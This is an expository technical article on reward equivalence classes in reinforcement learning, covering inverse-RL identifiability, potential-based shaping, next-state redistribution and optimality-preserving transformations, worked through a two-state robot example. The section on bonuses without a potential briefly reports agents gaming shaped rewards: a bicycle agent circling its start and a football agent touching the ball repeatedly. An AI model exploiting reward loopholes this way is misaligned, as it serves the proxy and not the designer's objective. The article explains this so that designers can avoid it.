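# Reward equivalence classes and what a reward can reveal about its designer's objective

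## Rewards, policies and objectives: what has to be told apart

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent or learner acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In an engineered system, a designer (a person or group) chooses the rule that produces the rewards in order to make something happen in the world. Many different rules would make the same behaviour best, and designers who want different things can write the same rule. Anyone who reasons backwards from behaviour or rewards to what the designer wanted therefore arrives at a set of candidates. A reward equivalence class is one such set, containing all the reward rules that agree on some chosen property, such as which behaviour is best.

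Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. If two rewards lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of expert demonstrations can separate them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward "partially identifiable", meaning that even unlimited data can only narrow it to a set of possible rewards.

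### The decision process

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition dynamics $\tau$, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability given by $\tau$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each transition $(s,a,s')$. The reward signal consists only of the numbers the learner receives in training, for the transitions it makes.

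Authors differ over what a reward may depend on. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write it as a function of state and action alone, because the next state adds no generality within one fixed environment. Replacing each $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the next state, because that replacement works for only one set of transition dynamics at a time. Including the next state admits more reward functions, so each equivalence class has more members.

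Rewards that arrive later count for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the return of a trajectory (an endless run of states and actions) is the sum of the shrunken rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 on every step from now on has return $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Skalse excludes a discount factor of 1, which could make the sum infinite, and a factor of 0, which would make every step a separate choice.

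A policy $\pi$ is a rule of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each action. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. Its Q-function is the return to expect from taking some particular action $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

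The advantage $\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ than to follow the policy $\pi$ there. Averaging $V^\pi$ over the starting states gives a single score $J(\pi)$ for the whole policy, and the policy ordering ranks all policies by that score.

The best achievable values satisfy a recursion that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

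$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_{a} Q^*(s,a).$$

These equations have exactly one solution, so $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are unique. An action is optimal in a state if it maximizes $Q^*$ there, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions. Several policies can be optimal because actions can tie. The optimal advantage is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others.

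### A two-state example

A world with two states, left and right, and two actions, stay and move, can illustrate everything above. The dynamics are deterministic. Staying keeps the agent where it is, and moving takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. Reward A gives 1 for staying on the right and 0 for everything else.

An agent that stays on the right forever receives a reward of 1 at every step, so $V^*(\text{right}) = 1 + 0.5 \times V^*(\text{right})$, which gives 2. On the left, both actions give an immediate reward of 0, and only the next state matters. Moving leads to a state worth 2 and is therefore worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Staying leads back to the left, and if the left is worth 1, staying is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Moving is better, so $V^*(\text{left}) = 1$, as assumed. Leaving the right also gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 1, which makes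 it worth 0.5.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward A | $Q^*$ | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay | left | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| left | move | right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right | stay | right | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| right | move | left | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The optimal policy is to move when left and stay when right. If the process starts in either state with equal chance, this policy scores $J = 1.5$. Of the three other deterministic policies, the one that always stays scores 1, because it earns 2 when the process starts on the right and nothing when it starts on the left. The policy that always moves scores 0, as does the one that stays when left and moves when right.

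A high score is not quite proof that a policy is optimal. Suppose the process always starts on the right. The policy that always stays then scores 2, the same as the optimal policy, because it never reaches the left, where staying would be wrong. For this reason Skalse defines an optimal policy by its actions in every state, and notes that a policy can have the maximum score without meeting this definition.

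### What the designer wants, what the rule pays, what the agent does

The designer's objective is what the person or group who set the reward wants to happen. The reward function is a rule for assigning numbers, and the behaviour is the policy the learner has after training on those numbers. Information is lost between the objective and the reward, and again between the reward and the behaviour.

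Suppose the two states are positions of a small robot, and the right-hand position is next to a spring-loaded door. One designer wants the robot to park there, out of the way. Another wants the door to stay open and has noticed that the parked robot props it. Both write down reward A. The second designer's objective depends on the door, which the two-state description leaves out, so it can't be inferred from the table above. If somebody fits a stronger spring and the door swings shut past the robot, reward A still gives the parked robot 1 per step, which suits the first designer but is useless to the second.

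Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. A designer who wants the robot on the right might give a reward of 1 for every step that ends there, including the step on which it arrives. Under this arrival reward, both states have a value of 2, whereas under reward A their values were 1 and 2. The optimal policy is still to move when on the left and stay when on the right.

The gap between objective and reward is practical as well as logical. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, describes how a designer may choose a reward by thinking of specific training scenarios and making sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in them. Later the agent meets a scenario that nobody had considered, such as a new type of terrain, and continues to optimise the same reward. Such a reward is a proxy reward, which the designer wrote down to stand in for the intended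 objective. How the designer chose it is also evidence about that objective.

The word "objective" has another use in this literature that can mislead. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) describes a many-to-one mapping from reward functions to objectives and defines an equivalence class as the reward functions that specify the same objective. An objective in this sense is whatever the members of a class have in common, so a reward determines its objective by definition. The designer's objective, by contrast, is a fact about a person, and the relation between rewards and designers' objectives is many-to-many. Reward A determines which policy is best in the two-state world, but it doesn't show whether its author cared about parking or about doors.

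### From data to reward, and from reward to objective

Inferring the designer's objective thus requires inferring the reward from data and then the objective from the reward. Success at one inference does not guarantee success at the other.

A learner in the two-state world that starts on the left and follows the optimal policy receives 0, then 1 at every step forever, so it observes the reward for two of the four possible transitions. If it also tries staying on the left and leaving the right, it observes all four. It then knows the reward on the transitions it has visited, because its data are the reward values themselves. ($R$ also assigns numbers to four impossible triples, such as staying on the left and landing on the right. The learner never observes these, but no policy's return depends on them.) Knowing all four rewards brings the learner no closer to knowing about the door, and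 more training in the same world would only repeat them.

An observer who sees only the agent's actions has to make both inferences, from actions to reward and from reward to objective. Work on inverse reinforcement learning mostly studies the first. This is reasonable when the demonstrator is a person and the reward function stands for that person's own preferences, because recovering the reward function also recovers the objective, insofar as a reward function can express one. When the demonstrator is a machine that somebody trained, even a perfect reconstruction recovers only the designer's reward function, and the designer's objective still has to be inferred from it.

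### Equivalence relative to an observation

To say which rewards a body of evidence leaves open, it helps to treat the evidence as a function of the reward. Let $f$ take a reward function and return whatever the observer gets to see: the optimal policies, say, or the Q-function, or a ranking of trajectories. Two rewards are equivalent under $f$ when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2).$$

This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because equality is, so it splits the space of all reward functions into non-overlapping classes. Skalse and colleagues call this the invariance partition of $f$.

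The partition depends on $f$. Consider three rewards: reward A, a doubled version that gives 2 for staying on the right, and the arrival reward, which gives 1 for every step ending on the right. If $f$ returns the optimal policies, all three are in the same class. If $f$ returns the policy ordering, the arrival reward is in a different class from the other two. When both starting states are equally likely, the arrival reward gives the policy that always moves and the policy that always stays the same average return of 1, whereas reward A gives the policy that always moves a return of 0, tied for last. If $f$ returns $Q^*$, all three rewards are in separate classes, and even reward A and its doubled version differ because doubling a reward doubles every Q-value. A claim that two rewards are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they agree on.

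When actions tie, there is more than one optimal policy, so $f$ should return the whole set. An observer who has seen only one of the demonstrator's optimal policies has less information than the full set provides. Cao and colleagues point out that all actions are optimal under a constant reward. The policy of moving when left and staying when right is therefore optimal for the reward that is zero everywhere, and an observer who has seen only this policy cannot exclude the zero reward. An observer who knew the full set of optimal policies could exclude it, because the set has one member under reward A and contains every policy under the zero reward.

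### How ambiguous the data are, and how much ambiguity a purpose can bear

The partition measures how ambiguous a data source is. Suppose the true reward is $R^*$ and a learning algorithm observes $f(R^*)$. With unlimited data, a reasonable algorithm converges to some $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$, but the data give no reason to prefer one such $R'$ over another. The algorithm could therefore converge to any reward in the class that contains $R^*$, but to no reward outside it.

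Applied to a purpose, the same construction measures tolerance. Let $g$ be the thing somebody wants to compute from the learned reward, for example an optimal policy. Any $R'$ with $g(R') = g(R^*)$ will do, however different it is from $R^*$ in other respects. The data are then certain to suffice for the purpose when, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Skalse and colleagues write this as $f \leq g$ and read it as "$f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$". Equivalently, every class in the partition of $f$ lies within a single class in the partition of $g$.

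In the two-state world, knowing the optimal policies is enough to build an agent that behaves optimally there, but not to choose between two flawed agents. Suppose one agent always moves, and the other stays in the left state and leaves the right state. They do equally well under Reward A, but the agent that always moves does better under the arrival reward. An observer who knows only the optimal policies cannot tell which of these comparisons is correct.

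The definition implies that $f \leq g$ whenever $g$ can be computed from $f$ without going back to the reward. Ambiguity can therefore stay the same or grow along a chain of computations, but never shrink. For example, the optimal actions are those with the largest $Q^*$ value in each state, so they inherit every ambiguity that $Q^*$ has. If $Q^*$ is too ambiguous for some purpose, anything derived from it alone will be too.

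How much ambiguity in an inferred reward is acceptable depends on what the reward is for. Skalse separates two motives for inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who wants to imitate a demonstrator doesn't need the demonstrator's true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation, but someone who wants to understand what the demonstrator is after does. The thesis is mainly concerned with the second motive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey applications in which different amounts of ambiguity are acceptable. In one, Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. On a fixed road map, any other reward with the same best routes would presumably have worked as well. In another, economists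 estimated Danish car owners' preferences under a very high tax on new cars to predict what would happen under a lower one, which Denmark had hardly ever tried. Much less ambiguity is acceptable here, because rewards that imply the same behaviour under the old tax may imply different behaviour under the new one. Cao and colleagues trace the point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policy around them changes, so a pattern fitted to the old rules is a poor guide to the new ones.

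### Origins of the problem

The inverse question was studied before machine learning took it up. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and its constraints, asked which criterion functions lead to that policy, and found methods of solution for some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman studied the question for linear systems with quadratic costs; *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) credits him with a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear policy to be optimal in such a problem. Economists had already met a milder form of the ambiguity. In the expected-utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, a person's preferences between gambles determine a utility function only up to a positive affine change (multiplying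 it by a positive constant and adding any constant). Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic version of the inference in 1978, using firms' demand for labour, and from the late 1980s John Rust and others developed dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which cites both Sargent and Rust. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping, a way of altering a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. In 2000 Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and called the existence of so many such rewards "degeneracy". The two fields continued largely separately, using different vocabularies for much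 the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust describe the difficulty they share in terms of a mapping from rewards, beliefs and discount factor to a policy. The identification problem asks whether that mapping can be inverted, and both literatures conclude that it cannot be without further restrictions.

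## Listing the changes to a reward that leave behaviour unchanged

A designer who wrote reward A could have written many other rewards and got a robot that behaves the same way. The easiest way to list these rewards is to list the changes that produce them from A, such as doubling every number or adding 3 to every number. Some changes preserve the whole policy ordering, while others preserve only the optimal policies and reorder the rest, which matters if training stops short of the optimum. The changes, roughly in order of increasing freedom, are scaling, shifting, potential shaping, next-state redistribution and the optimality-preserving transformations, which include all the others.

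### Scaling and shifting

A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every return by $c$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = c\,R(s,a,s') \quad\Rightarrow\quad G' = c\,G, \qquad J'(\pi) = c\,J(\pi).$$

Doubling reward A changes the scores of the four deterministic policies from 1.5, 1, 0 and 0 to 3, 2, 0 and 0, which leaves their order the same. Multiplying the reward by zero would give all policies the same score, and multiplying it by a negative constant would reverse their order.

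Adding a constant $k$ to every reward adds $k$ to the return at the first step, $\gamma k$ at the next, and so on:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + k \quad\Rightarrow\quad G' = G + \frac{k}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward changes every return by the same amount, so the policy ordering again stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.5, adding 3 to reward A raises the scores by 6, to 7.5, 7, 6 and 6. Subtracting 3 makes every reward negative, with −2 for staying on the right and −3 for everything else, but still ranks policies exactly as reward A does. As long as the process never ends, neither the overall size of the rewards nor their sign is evidence of what the designer wanted.

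### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds a different amount to each transition. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, which can be any assignment of numbers to states, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea of shaping to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on training animals through simple steps, and the mathematics to a result Porteus published in 1975. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) brought it to reinforcement learning, where designers often add rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success.

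The proof that shaping is harmless consists of adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory. Whatever potential the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With finitely many states, the potential is bounded, so the term containing $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's score falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, and the policy ordering stays the same. This argument doesn't depend on the transition dynamics, so it holds in every environment.

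The same sum, started from any state and any first action, gives

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s)-\Phi(s).$$

Shaping shifts the state value and the action value by the same amount, so their difference, the advantage, does not change. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy within 0.1 of the best under the original reward is still within 0.1 of the best under the shaped reward.

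In the two-state world, let the potential be 0 on the left and 2 on the right. Shaping reward A with this potential gives reward B, which is 1 for moving right, 0 for staying in either state, and −2 for moving left.

| State | Action | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B | Reward A shaped by $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| left | move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right | stay | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
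| right | move | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |

Rewards A and B rank all policies alike, although a reader would probably guess that A's designer wanted the robot to spend as much time as possible on the right and that B's designer cared about arrivals and departures. Starting on the left, the best policy collects 0, 1, 1, 1, … under A and 1, 0, 0, 0, … under B, and both sequences are worth 1. Starting on the right, it is worth 2 under A and 0 under B, and the difference is the potential of the right-hand state. With both starting states equally likely, each of the four scores is 1 lower under B than under A, which makes them 0.5, 0, −1 and −1.

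The last column uses the optimal values, 1 on the left and 2 on the right, as the potential. Each reward then becomes the optimal advantage from the table in the previous section, because $R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$, averaged over next states, is $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. All the optimal values become zero, and a learner can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. Klassen infers that a good potential approximates $V^*$. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid world where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The true reward was −1 per step, and their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of $V^*$. A shaped reward can thus combine the designer's goal with their beliefs about how to reach it.

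### Shaping as a first guess

Shaped and unshaped learners end up with the same optimal policies, but they may take different routes to them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out how the routes differ. The standard algorithm called Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step it corrects the entry for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

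$$\delta = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Suppose one learner receives shaped rewards and starts from a table $Q_0$, while an unshaped learner receives the original rewards and starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Give both the same experiences. As long as their tables differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, the unshaped learner's error is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\right]-Q(s,a)-\Phi(s) = r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

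which is also the shaped learner's error. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by $\Phi(s)$ afterwards, and by induction they always will.

For example, a learner trained on reward B from a table of zeros makes the same updates as one trained on reward A whose table starts with 2 for both actions on the right. On the first move from left to right, both learners have an error of 1. With reward B, the error comes entirely from the reward. With reward A, the learner receives no reward, and the error comes from the discounted value in its table, $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. A learner trained on reward A from a table of zeros would have an error of 0 and learn nothing from this move.

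If both learners choose actions by the differences between Q-values within a state, as most do, they also behave identically throughout training. Even someone with a complete record of their behaviour could not then tell whether the designer had shaped the reward or set the table's initial Q-values. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against extending this equivalence to arbitrary learning rules, neural networks in place of tables, or policies that depend on absolute Q-values.

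Wiewiora also warns, based on this result, that a poor potential can slow learning as much as initial values that are too low. In either case, the learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. Two rewards that rank policies identically can therefore produce very different agents if training stops early.

Potentials may also change during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if each transition uses the current potential on departure and the updated one on arrival. A potential that depends on the action is riskier, because the leftover term, $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, then depends on the agent's first action. In the two-state world, a potential of −1 on staying left and 0 elsewhere would raise the value of staying there first from 0.5 to 1.5, above the 1 for moving. Bahrpeyma writes that such advice is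 safe only if it enters the rule for selecting actions rather than the reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any reward function into a potential over states, actions and times, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

### Episodes that end

Many training set-ups stop when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. For an episode of $N$ steps, the shaped return is

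$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives a reward of 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the potential is 1,000 at the first state, 10 at the second and 0 at the state before them, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$. The agent then chooses the first state whenever the discount factor exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

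Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes the problem. If a time limit interrupts one episode in some state, that state can keep its usual potential in the episodes that pass through it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the fix intuitively. Shaping subtracts each state's potential at the next transition, which a final state doesn't have. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the last transition to zero, but this only moves the problem back a step, to the potentials of the states before the terminal ones.

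Reward B needs this correction if episodes are short. When an episode lasts a single step, a learner on the left gets 0 under reward A whatever it does, but reward B gives it 1 for moving. Setting the final potential to zero removes that extra reward, so all the learner's actions again give the same reward.

For the same reason, constant shifts can change behaviour in tasks that end, so the sign of a reward matters in those tasks. Adding $k$ to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of $-k/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, including the terminal ones, where it should be zero. Suppose the left-hand state has a third action, exit, which gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode. Under reward A, an agent on the left should exit, because moving is worth only 1. If every reward increases by 1, exiting is worth 2.5 and moving is worth 3, because an agent that carries on collects the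 extra 1 at every later step. A decrease can have the opposite effect. If exiting gives no reward, moving is better under reward A, but once every reward is lowered by 2, exiting is worth −2 and moving is worth −3.

This problem now arises in reward functions written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes generated rewards that leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so the optimal policy is not guaranteed to stay the same. Bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which trajectories are best.

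### Bonuses that have no potential

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen reduces the case to a row of positions, with a reward of −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal and no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for a forward step to 2, while a backward step still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, without limit, but receives the 100 only once. Subtracting 3 for each backward step makes the bonus a difference in potential and removes this gain. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a football-playing agent with a bonus for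 touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Discounting doesn't prevent this. In the two-state world, add a bonus $b$ to reward A for moving right and change nothing else. An agent on the right can stay there, which is worth 2, or shuttle back and forth, which is worth

$$0.5\,b + 0.5^3 b + 0.5^5 b + \dots = \tfrac{2}{3}b.$$

Shuttling is better when the bonus exceeds 3. Reward B also gives 1 more than reward A for moving right, but 1 less for staying there and 2 less for leaving.

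Bahrpeyma points out that potential shaping can add a nonzero amount to the return around a loop. Under the shaping term for reward B, leaving the right-hand state and coming back adds $-2 + 0.5\times 1 = -1.5$. Staying on the right for two steps also adds $-1 + 0.5\times(-1) = -1.5$. An agent gains nothing by looping because every path with the same start, end and number of steps adds the same amount.

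### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only additive change that is safe for every transition dynamics and every original reward. If an added term $F(s,a,s')$ cannot be written as $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for any potential $\Phi$, then there are some transition dynamics and some original reward $R$ for which no optimal policy under $R+F$ is optimal under $R$.

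A bonus that does not come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular case. For example, a bonus of 1 for moving right does not change the optimal policy for reward A. But if staying on the right gives a reward of only 1/6 per step, the bonus makes shuttling back and forth better than staying, because shuttling is worth 2/3 and staying for ever is worth 1/3.

Without the words "every original reward", the theorem would also conflict with scaling. Doubling reward A means adding A to itself, which leaves behaviour unchanged even though A is not a difference in potential, because the added term matches the original reward. Adding A to a reward of −½A would give ½A and reverse the agent's preferences.

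*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) connects the theorem to physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path, and physicists call a force field with this property conservative. The paper treats the shaping term as a discounted gradient of the potential and the return as an integral along a path. It calls a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and proves that the conservative rewards are exactly the shaping terms with bounded potentials.

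The proof of the converse, in outline, starts with an $F$ that is not conservative. There are then two endless routes from the same state, X and Y, such that $F$ adds $d$ more to X than to Y, for some $d > 0$. We can choose dynamics that let the agent take either route, and an original reward that makes Y better by $d/2$. Adding $F$ then makes X better by $d/2$, so the better route changes from Y to X.

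The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. People usually know more. In a grid world, they may be unsure where the walls are but know that the agent can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues represent such knowledge as a list of allowed transitions and ask which additive terms are safe for every original reward and all dynamics that use only transitions on the list. Potential shaping terms are still the only safe ones, provided that the list has what they call distinguishing actions. This means that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, the list allows one action to lead to one of them and a different action to the other.

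A change to the reward can leave behaviour unchanged without coming from a potential, even if it doesn't distinguish between actions. Suppose a process always starts with a coin toss, where the agent has only one available action, and never returns to that state. Adding 5 to the reward for heads changes no decision, but no potential produces this change. Later transitions carry no extra reward, so the potential would have to be zero after both heads and tails, and both outcomes would have to receive the same extra reward.

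Jenner and colleagues also give a practical test, based on the curl of a vector field, for whether $F$ is a shaping term. If it is, its discounted total must be the same along all two-step paths that share a start and an end. In the two-state world, an agent can get from left to left by staying twice or by moving twice. The shaping term in reward B adds 0 if the agent stays and $1+0.5\times(-2)=0$ if it moves, so it passes. A plain bonus of 1 for moving right adds 0 and 1, so it fails. If any two transitions out of a state can be followed by transitions to a common state, as they can here, then an $F$ that passes the test for all such paths is a shaping term.

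### What becomes safe once the dynamics are fixed

The converse is useful to a designer who doesn't know which environment the reward will be used in. Someone studying one trained agent often knows the environment and needs a change to leave behaviour unchanged only there, which is a much weaker requirement.

Next-state redistribution uses this knowledge. It permits any change that preserves the average reward for each state and action:

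$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\left[R'(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')\right].$$

Since expected returns depend only on these averages, every Q-value stays the same, and so does the policy ordering.

Suppose that an attempt to move right succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A reward of 1 for every attempt is equivalent to a reward of 1.25 for every success, because $0.8\times1.25=1$. It is also equivalent to a reward of 5 for every failure and nothing for success, because $0.2\times5=1$. One designer who rewards only success and another who rewards only failure can therefore give every policy the same expected return. The rewards in individual runs differ, and the equivalence depends on the success rate. At 50 per cent, a reward of 1.25 per success would average only 0.625 per attempt. Rewards for impossible transitions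 can take any value without changing the expected return.

If a reward may depend only on the state and action, even potential shaping requires knowing the dynamics. With a potential of 2 on the right, a successful move from the left should earn an extra 1, and a failed move should earn nothing extra. Because the reward can't depend on whether the move succeeded, the designer has to add the average, 0.8, which is correct only if the move succeeds 80% of the time.

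The optimality-preserving transformations go further, because they have to protect only the optimal actions for one particular reward. Under reward A, staying on the left falls short of the best action by 0.5, and leaving the right falls short by 1.5. A designer could therefore pay anything below 0.5 for staying left and anything below 1.5 for leaving the right, including any negative amount, without changing the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues define the whole class as follows. A reward $R_2$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\Psi$ on states such that, for every state and action,

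$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\right] \leq \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$.

To prove this, suppose $\Psi$ satisfies the condition. Every state has at least one optimal action under $R_1$, so the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions is $\Psi(s)$. $\Psi$ therefore solves Bellman's equation for $R_2$, which has only one solution, so $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of $R_2$. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under $R_2$, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under $R_1$. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of $R_2$ satisfies the condition.

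When the dynamics are deterministic, the definition gives a recipe for writing down every member of the class. Choose any $\Psi$, choose a penalty $d(s,a)$ that is zero for the optimal actions and positive for all others, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = \Psi(s)-\gamma\Psi(s')-d(s,a).$$

Reward A has values of 1 and 2, with penalties of 0.5 for staying left and 1.5 for leaving the right. The arrival reward, which gives 1 for every step that ends on the right, has values of 2 and 2 and penalties of 1 and 1. Shifting and shaping change the values but not the penalties, and scaling multiplies both penalties by the same number. Reward A, its doubled version and reward B therefore all have penalties in the ratio 1 to 3. This ratio determines how flawed policies compare, and an optimality-preserving transformation can change it arbitrarily.

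In an extreme case, $\Psi$ is zero and the reward is 0 for the optimal actions, −10 for staying on the left and −0.01 for leaving the right. The optimal policy is unchanged, but always staying now scores −10 instead of 1, and always moving scores −0.01 instead of 0. A learner that falls short of the optimum could therefore settle on always staying under reward A and on always moving under the new reward.

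## Finding what each kind of data can settle

An observer who sees only optimal behaviour learns which actions are best, but not how bad the others are. Some other kinds of data show both. For each of the common kinds, Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward would leave unlimited data of that kind unchanged. Their results can be used as a lookup table that lists, for each kind of data, the differences between rewards that it can never reveal.

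Several entries involve agents or people who make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Adv}^*$ is the optimal advantage. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the agent acts almost at random, and when $\beta$ is large, it almost always takes the best action. An entropy-maximising policy has a similar formula, but it is optimal for an agent that receives a bonus for acting randomly and accounts for that bonus when planning.

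The usual model of a person comparing two trajectories has the same shape. If their returns are $G_1$ and $G_2$, the person prefers the second with probability

$$P = \frac{\exp(\beta G_2)}{\exp(\beta G_1)+\exp(\beta G_2)}.$$

A noisy rater often makes mistakes when the returns are close and rarely does when they are far apart. A noiseless rater always prefers the larger return. Raters may compare full trajectories from a starting state, or fragments, which are finite runs that can start in any state and can be as short as one step or even empty. They may also choose between lotteries, such as an even chance of either of two full trajectories.

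| Unlimited data | What can still differ in the reward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every possible step | Values on impossible transitions | The data are the rewards themselves. |
| Return of every full trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero in all starting states; unreachable transitions | Shaping changes a return only by the potential of the state it starts from. |
| Q-function, of the optimal policy or any known policy | Next-state redistribution | Bellman's equation turns Q-values back into the average reward for each state and action. |
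| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy | Shaping; next-state redistribution | The probabilities depend on differences between Q-values in the same state, which shaping doesn't change. |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving transformation | The data show which actions are best but not by how much. |
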